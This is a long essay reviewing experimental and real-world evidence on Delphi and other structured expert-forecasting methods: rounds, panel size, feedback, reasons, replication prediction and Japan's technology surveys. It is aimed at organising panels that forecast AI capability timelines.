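Dalkey and his RAND colleagues ran the first large series of experiments in 1968. They paid students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions in 14 groups of 11 to 30 people. In a standard session, a group estimated 20 figures, saw the median and quartiles of its answers for each, and estimated them again. The researchers gave them no outside information, so any improvement had to come from what the students already knew between them.

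In 220 such comparisons, the group's median moved closer to the truth 89 times, moved further away 51 times and stayed the same 80 times. About 64% of the changes were improvements, a share that chance would rarely produce, and none of the 11 groups had more losses than gains. But the improvement was small. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) gives the average log error of the 1968 control groups as 1.04 before feedback and 1.00 after it. The typical median was therefore wrong by a factor of 2.8 in the first round and 2.7 in the second.

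Dalkey ran two experiments to test whether some of that small gain came from thinking again, with or without feedback. In the first, two groups re-estimated 20 figures a day later. The group that saw no feedback improved on 9 and got worse on 9, while the group that saw the medians and quartiles improved on 8 and got worse on 5. In the second, a single group answered again after half an hour without feedback. It improved on 4 questions and got worse on 7.

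Dalkey concluded that reconsidering alone does not help, and that the same groups definitely improved once they received feedback in a third round. In his table, however, only the group that had waited half an hour improved overall in that round, getting better on 9 questions and worse on 5. The group that had waited a day got better on 6 and worse on 6. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

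Dalkey also asked students to rate their confidence or competence, generally from 1 to 5. Unlike in RAND's earlier experiments, those who gave themselves high ratings were never more accurate than their whole group. The group's average rating was more useful. Groups made smaller errors on the questions they rated higher, and separate groups largely agreed about which questions they knew least about, with an average correlation of 0.81.

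The average self-rating was most useful when combined with the spread of first-round answers. When the average rating was at least 3 and the standard deviation of the logged answers was below 0.5, the median was typically off by about 15%. When ratings were equally high but the standard deviation was 1.5 or more, the median was typically off by a factor of nearly five. Some of these categories contained few questions, however. Organisers of a timeline panel could therefore use self-ratings to identify questions the panel finds hard, but these results don't justify giving confident panelists' answers more weight.

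### From almanacs to predictions

Dalkey and Brown repeated the procedure with forecasts because, unlike almanac questions, they have answers that nobody knows yet. In May 1969 they divided 151 students into eight groups of about 20, each of which answered 20 of 40 questions about events up to about six months ahead. The students estimated, for example, how many hijackings to Cuba there would be that summer, and how many minutes the first American astronaut to leave the landing module would spend on the Moon.

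The researchers could eventually score 32 of the questions, which varied widely in difficulty. On average, the first-round medians were within 4% of the winning speed at the Indianapolis 500, but they were off by a factor of five on the moonwalk and by a factor of nearly 50 on the number of new homes started in July.

Feedback worked at least as well as it had with almanac questions. The medians improved in 45 cases, got worse in 14 and stayed the same in 69. Of the medians that changed, 76% improved, compared with 60% in a set of almanac questions. The average error again fell by only about 4%. The students again converged too much. On 29 of the 32 questions, the spread of their answers shrank proportionally more than the error.

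The comparison also gives a reason to doubt the almanac results. Dalkey and Brown examined 148 almanac questions on which the median had changed. When the group had started too low, 71% of the changes were improvements, but when it had started too high, only 26% were. The students apparently tended to revise upwards whether or not they needed to. They did well overall because they had started too low on 110 of the 148 questions. If they had started too high as often as too low, only about 49% of the changes would have been improvements. On the forecasts, about three quarters of the changes were improvements, whether the group had started too low or too high. Dalkey and Brown could not explain why the forecasts differed from the almanac questions in this way.

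Half the groups in this experiment gave single estimates, and the other half gave 25%, 50% and 75% values, as in two of Dalkey's earlier experiments. The average log error was 0.96 for single estimates and 0.89 for the middle value of the three, but the difference was not statistically significant. Organisers can therefore ask each panelist for a distribution without much concern that the central estimate will be less accurate.

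These forecasts were still easier than capability timelines in that students could start from a rough idea of past votes, road deaths or baseball results. They had no such starting point for the moonwalk, and only three of the other 31 questions produced larger errors.

### Counting wins and losses

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed experiments comparing Delphi panels with "statistical groups", meaning first-round aggregates or the averages of people who never interacted. Delphi did better in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, it did better in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two.

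Rowe and Wright (2001) list the studies behind these totals in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. Accuracy increased significantly from round to round in only five of the 12 studies in which Delphi beat statistical groups, and two of those five papers may have used the same data. Five other studies found Delphi better more often than not, or better by a margin that was not statistically significant.

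The remaining two wins held only under some conditions. Jolson and Rossow found that panels became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on other questions. Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen, but not of whether it would happen. This is only partly encouraging for capability timelines, because a good timeline also has to give the probability that the capability never arrives.

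A more serious problem is that a first-round aggregate gives panelists no chance to reconsider. A fairer control group would answer twice without seeing any feedback. According to Rowe and Wright, studies with such a control group suggest that feedback is superfluous or even harmful. They attribute this partly to the feedback itself, which was usually a mean or median without arguments. But the studies behind the 12 wins often used equally limited feedback, so some of the improvement credited to Delphi may have come from panelists reconsidering their answers.

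Adding up the experiments is also questionable because they used very different participants, tasks and feedback, and because the count gives a barely detectable gain the same weight as a large one. Rowe and Wright compared testing these simplified versions of Delphi to racing a Pekinese to find out whether dogs are faster than cats. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, made a similar criticism, that validation studies were few and often left out important details.

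There is even less evidence about meetings. Dalkey divided ten graduate students into two groups of five, which alternated between discussing questions and answering questionnaires. The questionnaires produced the better answer on 13 of the 20 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 23 students received feedback and then discussed the questions in twos and threes. Feedback improved the group's median on 8 questions and made it worse on 4, while discussion improved it on 9 and made it worse on 8.

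Campbell's 1966 study of economic forecasts favored Delphi more clearly. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of the 16 series, and the groups free to choose their method were more accurate on 2. When Campbell later called the groups together to discuss some of the series, the Delphi groups made their forecasts worse in 7 of 9 cases, while the others improved theirs in 6 of 9. The Delphi forecasts had more room to get worse because they were more accurate to begin with.

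Some later papers overstate this evidence. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists a study by Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick from around 1950 as one in which Delphi outperformed uncontrolled discussion. But according to Dalkey, RAND's work at that time dealt mainly with better statistical treatment of individual opinions, and he and Helmer added repeated rounds with feedback only in 1953.

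A more recent experiment found smaller differences between methods. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) had 227 people estimate ten factual percentages using one of four methods: a meeting, a nominal group (the estimate-talk-estimate design), Delphi or a prediction market, in which participants trade contracts and the price serves as the forecast. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods. Delphi was more accurate than meetings on two questions and about as accurate on the other eight. Prediction markets were less accurate than meetings on three questions and more accurate on none. Delphi was also more accurate than the simple average of people's initial estimates. The experiment could not show how well each method draws out special knowledge, because no participant had any that the others lacked.

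### How many rounds

Four experiments followed accuracy beyond a second round. In Dalkey's first comparison of Delphi with meetings, groups of five answered each questionnaire four times and sometimes gave reasons. For *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, Brockhoff (1975) recruited 32 bank employees in Kiel, Germany, and divided them into groups of 5, 7, 9 and 11. They answered questions about finance and trade five times at computer terminals. Half the questions were about facts roughly six months old, and most of the others were about what would happen within the next six months. Panelists whose estimates fell outside the middle half of the estimates could give reasons.

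In *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*, Boje and Murnighan (1982) had 324 undergraduates work on four problems three times each, in groups of 3, 7 or 11. Some groups exchanged written feedback between attempts, and others talked face to face. Erffmeyer and colleagues (1986) set out to find the best number of rounds.

| Experiment | Rounds | How accuracy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dalkey, groups of five | 4 | Best in round 2, then worse |
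| Boje and Murnighan, written feedback | 3 | Fell on three of the four problems |
| Brockhoff | 5 | Rose until round 3, then fell |
| Erffmeyer and colleagues | More than 4 | Rose until round 4, then levelled off |

The experiments suggest that panels gain little from a fifth round, but the table does not show which number of rounds is best. If all five rounds were equally accurate except for random variation, the second, third or fourth would still appear most accurate about 60% of the time. Choosing the best round after seeing the results therefore exaggerates the case for stopping there.

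Some evidence also suggests that most of the benefit comes early. In Sniezek's *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), established work groups made four real sales forecasts using several methods. The largest improvements over the average of people's initial forecasts came from Delphi's first round and from a method in which groups used the forecast of the member they judged most accurate.

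Rowe and Wright recommend three rounds of structured questions, but they describe the evidence as limited and allow for more rounds if the answers still vary widely. Extra rounds also tend to make more people drop out. If the worst forecasters leave, the average will improve, but the busiest people might leave instead, and Rowe and Wright knew of no evidence on which is more common. Organisers can check whether a change in the median comes from revisions or departures by recalculating the earlier medians using only the people who stayed.

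### How many panelists

Direct comparisons of panel size have found little effect. Brockhoff found no clear differences in accuracy among his four groups, and Boje and Murnighan found no significant differences between groups of 3, 7 and 11. But neither result shows that size is unimportant. Brockhoff had only one group of each size and chose each group's questions at random from a larger pool, so chance differences between the groups' members or questions could easily have hidden a modest effect.

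The effect of panel size may well be modest. If the correlation between panelists' errors were 0.3, going from five people to 11 would cut the typical error of their average by only about 9%, and an experiment would need many groups of each size to detect that.

Dalkey got a clearer result by simulating groups. He drew random sets of individual answers from his experiments and compared the errors of the medians for sets of different sizes. The average error fell substantially as the sets grew, and it was still falling at 29, the largest size he used. He also drew pairs of sets and correlated their medians over 20 questions. The correlation rose with set size, so the medians of larger panels were more repeatable as well as more accurate.

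These synthetic groups show only the effect of combining more independent answers. Their members did not read one another's reasons, drop out or tire of long summaries. The students' answers to the same questions also varied widely, so averaging could remove more individual error than it would in a panel whose members make similar mistakes.

Rowe and Wright trace the usual advice to invite five to twenty experts to a suggestion that Armstrong made in 1985 about groups in general. The advice does not come from an experiment showing that panels of this size do better than smaller or larger ones. Rowe and Wright also cite Hogarth's model, but say that there is no firm rule and that the optimal size is uncertain. Their reasons for a limit are mostly practical, since more panelists cost more and produce more arguments for everyone to read. An organiser who needs only numbers in the first round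 could reasonably poll fifty people, then ask a smaller and more varied group to exchange reasons.

### Numbers, reasons and facts

Dalkey found in his experiments that giving reasons did not help panelists, although it took them much longer than revising a number. One group gave reasons for any second-round answers that fell outside the first-round interquartile range, and read a summary of these reasons before the third round. Its medians then improved on 4 questions and got worse on 8, while those of a control group that saw only numbers improved on 4 and got worse on 1. Dalkey did not find these differences significant.

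Dalkey's students may have had few good reasons to share. If nobody knows much about telephones in Africa, written explanations mostly lead people to treat each other's guesses as evidence. Dalkey warned that his experiments had added opinions to other opinions, and that factual information might have a different effect.

Dalkey and Brown published some evidence that relevant facts improve a panel's estimates. In a series of almanac experiments from 1969, some groups received an additional relevant fact before round two. Their average log error fell by 37%, from 1.28 to 0.81, so the typical median went from being wrong by a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 2.2. The control groups, which received only ordinary feedback, improved by 5%, from 1.20 to 1.14. However, the organisers supplied the fact, whereas in a real Delphi study somebody on the panel has to know it, mention it and persuade the others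 that it is true.

In a 1990 experiment, Sniezek gave all her panelists the same information, and Delphi did no better than a simple average. Rowe and Wright point out that such a panel had no basis for improving.

Rowe and Wright's own 1996 experiment gives more support to sharing reasons. They compared panelists who merely answered again, panelists who saw averages, and panelists who saw reasons without averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least often, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. Best (1974) also found some benefit from adding reasons to averages. On this evidence, Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking every panelist for reasons, because people with similar forecasts may have reached them in different ways.

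In an experiment by Bolger and colleagues (2011), the majority's opinion was the strongest influence on whether panelists changed their minds, even when the feedback included reasons. This suggests that panelists who know the majority's view may give the arguments less attention than the organisers intend. Organisers could show the reasons first and add a separate step to show the median later.

Asking related questions is another way to bring out relevant knowledge. Dalkey had students answer two subsidiary questions for each main one, then showed them the group's answers to all three. In one experiment this seemed to help slightly, and in another the medians got worse more often than they improved. A timeline panel may want linked questions for other reasons, but they may not improve the main forecast.

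### Lorenz and Becker

Two well-known studies of crowds seem to conflict on whether people should see one another's answers. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, make five successive estimates of quantities such as Switzerland's population density. Between rounds, some groups saw the average or every individual estimate, and others saw nothing. The groups that saw this information converged, but their collective estimates did not become more accurate. Participants also grew more confident, which could mislead anyone who relied on them. In a published reply, Farrell pointed out that individuals had still benefited.

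Becker and colleagues (2017) put more than 1,300 online participants into groups and showed most of them the average answer of a few neighbours in a network. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the group's mean became more accurate. In centralised networks, where everyone could see one person's estimate, the group moved towards that estimate, whether or not it was right.

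Several differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Both found that estimates converged, but convergence improves the group's answer only if the less accurate participants revise more. That happened in Becker's experiment, where the more accurate participants revised less, like Dalkey's holdouts. Lorenz's team also measured the crowd's answer using logarithms, which reduce the effect of extreme guesses, whereas Becker's main results concern the ordinary mean, which can improve considerably when a few people revise very high answers downward. Becker's experiment also had about nine times as many participants, so it was better able to detect a small gain.

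A Delphi study that returns only the median resembles a decentralised network, because no panelist is more central than the others. If the study also returns reasons, and one panelist writes a persuasive paragraph while nineteen write a few words each, that panelist's argument may become as influential as the most visible person in Becker's networks. Whether this helps depends on whether the argument is correct. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changes of opinion after a group exchange are most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and protects minority views.

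### Students and experts

Most of this evidence comes from students guessing at facts they had little reason to know. Such experiments show well how people react to a summary of other people's numbers. In both the almanac and the prediction experiments, the spread of estimates fell faster than their error, and there is no obvious reason why professional knowledge would prevent this.

The experiments cannot show how often an expert panel contains useful knowledge that only some of its members have. If expert panels often do, experiments on students will underestimate the benefit of exchanging reasons. Jolson and Rossow's panels of computing staff and naval personnel improved only within their own fields. When Riggs had students forecast the points difference in college football games, Delphi helped more with the game they knew more about. Rowe and Wright expect experts to keep their first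 estimates unless the feedback gives them a reason to change. Experts might therefore converge less than students, and for better reasons, although they could also hold on to a mistake they all learned from the same textbooks.

Sackman claimed in his 1975 book *Delphi Critique* that experts and laymen usually produce indistinguishable results. If he was right, the results of experiments on students also apply to experts, but there is less reason to recruit experts. Dalkey found that even skills that seem relevant can be a poor guide to accuracy, as humanities students made better estimates than students of the hard sciences.

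Brockhoff's bank employees are probably the closest match to a small professional panel. They did better with Delphi than in meetings on factual questions, but worse on forecasts. This is some evidence against extending results from almanac questions to forecasting. However, Brockhoff gave panelists background information only for the factual questions, and the forecasts may also have been harder, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference.

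Practice with known answers could be another important difference. In one experiment, Dalkey told students the true answer after each question. Their individual first estimates improved over the 20 questions, and by the later ones feedback between rounds no longer improved the group's median. Weather forecasters learn the true answer every day, but AI researchers who forecast capabilities may wait years for theirs. A closer test would ask AI researchers to forecast results due within a few months, such as benchmark scores. Half of them would see the panel's answers and reasons before revising, and the other half would answer twice without seeing them.

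## Forecasts outside AI that were checked against events

Panels that forecast events a few months ahead have usually become a little more accurate after their members saw and discussed one another's answers. The gains vary between studies, though, and few studies had a control group. Forecasts made decades ahead are much harder to assess. The longest record comes from Japan, where government surveys have asked thousands of experts about future technology since 1971. But the reviewers who checked these forecasts recorded only whether each development had happened, and did not compare its date with the predicted one.

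### The Great Barrier Reef

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed test of the IDEA protocol, in which panelists estimate privately, discuss and estimate again. The study randomly assigned 76 people, mostly with a background in ecology, to eight groups of nine or ten. They estimated 14 quantities that monitoring agencies would soon measure on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef and the number of days the water would be warmer than 28°C. Participants submitted their second estimates by early April 2016, and the answers became available between May and October. The team could score only 13 questions because the method of counting stranded turtles changed during the study.

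Because IDEA panelists choose how confident to be in their own ranges, the team stretched or shrank every range to 80% confidence. For example, if someone was 60% sure and put the lower limit 9 units below the best guess, the 80% limit was 9 × 80/60 = 12 units below it. Participants saw a graph of their group's answers, discussed them by email for ten days and answered again. Eighteen people dropped out, which left groups of five to nine.

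The team measured error on a logarithmic scale, after adjusting for the spread of answers to each question. A perfect answer scores zero, and the largest possible error on a question is about 0.31.

| Whose estimate | Median error, round 1 | Median error, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| The average of a group of 5–9 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| The average of all 58 who finished (one estimate) | 0.030 | 0.029 |

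Averaging the first-round answers reduced the typical error more than twice as much as the later discussion did. Six of the eight groups still improved in round two, and two got worse. The groups' 80% intervals contained the truth 77% of the time instead of 69%, without becoming wider on average. With 13 questions, that is one more correct interval per group.

Some of the improvement came from correcting mistakes. One participant entered 60 starfish per two-minute tow, realised the error during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. If the other eight members of a group had all answered 0.14, the wrong entry would have raised the group's mean to 6.8 and the correction would have lowered it to 0.19, while the median would have stayed at 0.14. Hemming's team reported means, so a panel that reports medians might gain less from this kind of discussion. In the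 typical group, only 52% of the changes to estimates were improvements.

The study had no control group that answered twice without feedback, so some people may have improved simply by looking at the questions again. Rowe and Wright had left open whether the worst forecasters are the most likely to drop out. In this study, the people who dropped out, mostly because they were too busy, had been about as accurate in round one as those who stayed.

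Hemming and her colleagues concluded that larger groups bring little benefit, because the average of all 58 participants was no more accurate than that of a typical small group. Thirteen questions are too few to establish this. If the correlation between participants' errors were 0.3, the typical error of a panel of 58 would be only about 12% smaller than that of a panel of seven, and a difference that small could easily have gone undetected in this study.

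Years of experience and self-rated knowledge were no help in choosing accurate participants. Men's 80% intervals contained the truth 61% of the time and women's 81%, partly because women gave wider intervals. The team compared many characteristics, so this difference may not recur. But participants had recommended more than twice as many men as women as experts, so an organiser who recruits only by recommendation could end up with an overconfident panel.

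Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, found that the protocol also performed well on yes-or-no questions about world politics, compared with both an equally weighted average and a prediction market.

### Predicting whether studies would replicate

In the repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne, participants use the IDEA protocol to estimate the probability that researchers who repeat a published study will find a statistically significant result in the same direction. Groups usually have four to seven members, and a single group can assess dozens of studies, so the project produces far more scored answers than most Delphi studies.

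In the first test, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, had five groups of five people assess the replicability of the same 25 findings over two days. Participants spent about 15 minutes reading about each finding and making a private estimate, then about 15 minutes discussing it face to face before estimating again. Their average Brier score, on which lower is better, fell by 0.03; individual first-round scores had ranged from 0.127 to 0.251. Of the 625 pairs of estimates, 254 improved after discussion, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. The average of everyone's final probabilities was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings, or 84%.

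That figure may be too high for ordinary use. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, warn that some participants may have known the replication results, which other teams had already published. The organisers left out findings that had attracted media attention and asked anyone who knew an outcome to stay out of the discussion, but those participants could still enter the right answer privately. Most participants were also psychologists assessing psychology, where they could recognise weak methods more easily than in other fields.

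A later experiment with new replications was less encouraging. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), undergraduates and more experienced researchers assessed claims about the pandemic. Other teams then tested 29 of the claims with large enough samples. After discussion, the share of claims that the groups put on the correct side of 50% rose from 59% to 66% among the undergraduates but fell from 69% to 64% among the more experienced researchers. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been correct 66% of the time, since 19 of the 29 did.

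The study's other measure of accuracy was 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. On this measure, groups of experienced researchers scored 0.57 before discussion and 0.56 after it, and groups of undergraduates scored 0.54 both times. Because the measure is not a proper score, it can reward exaggerated probabilities, and always saying 100% would have scored 0.66. On both measures, the second round improved accuracy little, if at all.

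The experienced researchers knew more about statistics and research methods than the undergraduates did, but few had studied the particular topics, which included pandemic humour in Italy and the severity of COVID-19 among older Mexicans. With little relevant knowledge to share, they may have been in the same position as Jolson and Rossow's panels when those panels answered questions outside their field.

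The largest test falls between these two. Both repliCATS and a team called Replication Markets predicted whether some 3,000 published social science papers would replicate. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and 33 co-authors checked the predictions against 37 new replications. The repliCATS groups were right 68% of the time (range 59% to 78%), and Replication Markets, which used surveys and trading, was right 73% of the time (range 68% to 76%). According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the wider programme tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them. If the 37 papers were typical of these, both methods did considerably better than giving the same answer for every paper. The difference between 68% and 73% is only about two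 papers out of 37, so neither method was clearly more accurate.

It is also unclear how much of this success comes from the discussion. In an earlier project with 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, forecasts from a simple survey with no feedback were on the correct side of 50% for 18 experiments, as were those from a prediction market. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares prediction markets with predictive power, a statistical measure, for 70 replications. Both predicted the outcomes well, but the markets overestimated how often findings would replicate, and the paper recommends predictive power as a cheap alternative. A panel's forecasts are worth paying for only if they improve on such baselines.

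Experts can also be wrong together. Wintle's team describes a survey on five studies in preclinical cancer research. In that survey, 73% of the experts' forecasts favoured replication, yet none of the five studies replicated. Five results are weak evidence about cancer research in general, but they show a shared error that adding more panelists would not have removed.

### The Good Judgment Project

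The Good Judgment Project tested group forecasting on a much larger scale. It competed in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services, began in 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, usually less than a year ahead, and could update them as often as they liked until each question closed.

Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that three measures improved accuracy. The first was a short training course that taught forecasters to begin with how often similar events had happened and to avoid common biases. The second was working in teams, which let them share information and challenge one another's reasoning. The third was placing the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, called superforecasters, in elite teams. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*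 (2015) reports that training improved accuracy by roughly 10% and that people in teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone.

The project assigned forecasters to training and ordinary teams at random, so those two comparisons are true experiments. It chose the superforecasters for their earlier results, so their later success reflects both their own skill and the effect of working in a strong team. Forecasters who updated often tended to be more accurate, but they chose to do so and may also have been more diligent in other ways. Their updates could take account of recent news, whereas in a Delphi round the only new information comes from the panel.

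*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared ways to combine forecasts. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, some by trading in a market and others by stating probabilities. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the probabilities stated by teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the combined probability away from 50%.

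This last adjustment helps when forecasters have different evidence. If several forecasters each say 70% for different reasons, pooling their evidence would make them more confident, so the average of 70% is too cautious. A common formula replaces the average probability p with p^a / [p^a + (1 − p)^a], where a is greater than 1. If a is 2, 70% becomes about 84%. The organisers choose a by checking which value would have worked best on past questions. If the forecasters all relied on the same evidence, they have nothing to pool, and the adjustment would make the combined forecast overconfident.

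As in Delphi, the project's forecasters stated their own probabilities, read other people's reasons and could revise, and the group's forecast was a statistical summary that nobody had to endorse. But there were no fixed rounds, team members could build reputations under their usernames, and forecasters regularly learned how accurate they had been. The teams' advantage might therefore come from motivation or practice as much as from exchanging reasons. The results support giving a panel a short training course and scoring its members on questions that resolve quickly, but they do not show how many Delphi rounds to run.

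### Weighting experts by test questions

Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on test questions. Experts first answer questions from their own field to which the organisers know, or will soon know, the answers, giving 5%, 50% and 95% values for each. Each expert's weight is their statistical accuracy multiplied by a score for how narrow their distributions are, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a chosen threshold get no weight. If one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1.2 for narrowness, and another scores 0.01 and 2.5, their products are 0.6 and 0.025, so the first gets 96% of the weight. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies in support of this approach. To check the weights on questions that had not been used to set them, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, repeatedly divided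 the test questions in 33 studies into a set for calculating the weights and a set for checking them. The weighted forecasts had a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies because they were more precise, although their statistical accuracy on the new questions was somewhat lower. The method therefore suits organisers who want a narrower range and have enough test questions, but it has no direct support for forecasts decades ahead, where an expert's short-range record may be a poor guide.

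### Japan's technology surveys

Japan has run a national Delphi survey of future technology about every five years since 1971. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes how experts on science and technology estimate, over two rounds, when each of hundreds of developments will happen. The surveys cover the next 30 years. Each receives between 1,300 and 2,500 responses, while most advice on Delphi recommends panels of five to twenty.

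The first check of the forecasts came with the fifth survey. According to NISTEP, the Japanese government institute responsible for the survey, reviewers assessed 530 of the 644 topics from 1971 and found that 64% had happened at least in part. They assessed the topics that experts had expected to happen before 1991, and apparently added later ones only if they had already happened. This raises the success rate somewhat. If 30 of the 530 topics were such additions, the rate for those due before 1991 would be about 62%. If none of the 114 omitted topics had happened, the rate for the whole list would be 53%.

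Later surveys repeated the exercise. For the ninth, completed in 2010, twelve panels of experts reviewed the topics from the first five surveys and sorted them into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized". A topic was partially realized if some of its content had come about, or if it had come about from some points of view but not all. The panels judged about 70% of the topics to be fully or partially realized.

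IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows how each survey stood roughly 20 years after it took place.

| Survey | Number of topics | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

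The headline rate of about 70% depends heavily on counting partly realised topics as successes. The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, from 28% to 10%, but Japan's experts did not necessarily become worse at forecasting. Yokoo notes that later surveys included more topics in basic science, which may take longer or be harder to declare finished. The judges also changed, and some topics in a survey that looks 30 years ahead were not yet due after 20 years.

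The reviewers did not compare the predicted dates with the actual ones because, as Yokoo explains, it can be difficult to say exactly when something was realised. A development that arrived 15 years late therefore counts as a success if it arrived before the review. This is the biggest limitation for anyone interested in timelines, and timing was the one part of a forecast that Delphi improved in the experiment by Parenté and colleagues.

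Yokoo's examples show how large the errors in dates could be. In 1977 the experts expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading to be in practical use by 1993. In the 1982 survey the question appeared in two fields, and the forecasts were 1999 and 2003. They moved to 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and to 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey. Each forecast was 15 to 21 years after the survey that produced it. Forecasts of a traffic control system for large cities also slipped, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth.

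Other developments came sooner than the experts expected. Reviewers looking back after 20 years found that 20% to 30% of the topics with predicted dates still in the future had already come about, at least in part. In the life sciences, 29 of the 46 topics that experts in 1992 had expected after 2010 had at least partly come about by the time of the review. Just before scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts in a survey predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would be possible in 2015. Dolly had been born the previous July, so some of the experts may have been forecasting an event that had already happened. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which can hide a minority who expect a breakthrough.

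The surveys repeatedly gave similar dates for some hard problems and missed sudden advances in others, so their errors were not consistently early or late. If Yokoo's institute had averaged all the errors together, these two faults could have cancelled out and made the dates look more accurate than they were.

### A Delphi forecast from 1969, reviewed by its contributors

Kreling (1977) reached a harsher verdict in a much smaller review, *Should we trust the oracle?*, after asking contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to judge it with hindsight. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Kreling concluded that the value of the Delphi study was in considerable doubt.

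The review took place only about eight years after the forecast, which may have made the panel look more optimistic than it was. The predictions that come due first include those dated too early, while many cautious ones remain untested. Disappointed contributors may also judge their own project harshly. But the result is a useful warning for panels forecasting a fast-moving field, because an organisation that acts on a forecast usually has to rely on the nearest dates first.

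### Objections to the scorecards

A realisation rate means little without a baseline, because it depends on how hard the questions are. A survey could reach 95% by asking whether computers will become faster, or 5% by asking only about dramatic breakthroughs. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) raises this objection to forecasts that did not come from a Delphi panel. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century, and eight experts later judged about 45 of them accurate. But nobody had asked other informed people in 1967 how likely each innovation was, so it is hard to say whether 45 was a good result.

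Yokoo replies that Japan's surveys included deliberately challenging topics and sometimes technologies that could not all succeed together, so a rate near 70% is more impressive than it would be for a list of safe predictions. This is a fair point against anyone who expects 100%, but it doesn't show what rate an ordinary guesser would have achieved. To find out, the organisers would have needed a second group to rate the same topics at the time.

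Stated probabilities would also have made these forecasts easier to evaluate. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind their list. If they meant that each innovation had a 92.5% chance, and 45 of the 100 happened, their average Brier score was 0.47, nearly twice as bad as saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser thinks they were this overconfident, but acknowledges that the passage could mean something weaker. The Japanese reviews can't be used to check for overconfidence, because they report no probability that each topic would happen by its predicted date.

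Judges can interpret vaguely worded forecasts differently. The eight experts who assessed Kahn and Wiener's list varied greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and least on items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Using several independent judges and publishing their disagreement, as that review did, is only a partial remedy, because adding judges cannot establish what the original forecaster meant.

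Judges may also be lenient. Yokoo lists 13 topics from 1992 that reviewers considered realised more than five years early, all of them only partially. They include space tourism around the Earth and "artificial intelligence technology that mimicks the thought process in the brain", which experts had predicted for 2017 and reviewers judged partially realised by the end of 2009. Readers can correct for this by counting only full successes, but that may be too strict. In 1992 experts expected an international digital telephone network, ISDN, to reach almost every country by 2004. Reviewers counted it as unrealised because another technology had replaced it, although people could by then exchange data around the world over the internet.

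When governments use surveys to plan research, a ministry may fund a technology because experts consider it promising, and the forecast may then help bring the technology about. This makes a high success rate weaker evidence of foresight, though it is not an objection to using the survey for planning.

### Horizons and types of question

For quantities due within about six months, the reef study offers some support for a second estimate after discussion, mainly to catch misunderstandings and to make the intervals contain the true value more often without widening them. For yes-or-no questions over similar or somewhat longer periods, the Good Judgment Project gives stronger evidence for training, teamwork and careful aggregation. The replication studies suggest that discussion helps most when participants know the subject. None of these findings depends on using more than two rounds.

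Japan's surveys support the more modest claim that experts looking 20 years or more ahead can list technologies most of which will arrive in some form. The surveys do not show that the predicted dates were accurate, or that a panel of ten would have done as well as a panel of two thousand. A capability timeline has to give dates over a similarly long horizon, and neither the short-range tests nor the Japanese realisation rates measure how accurate such dates are.

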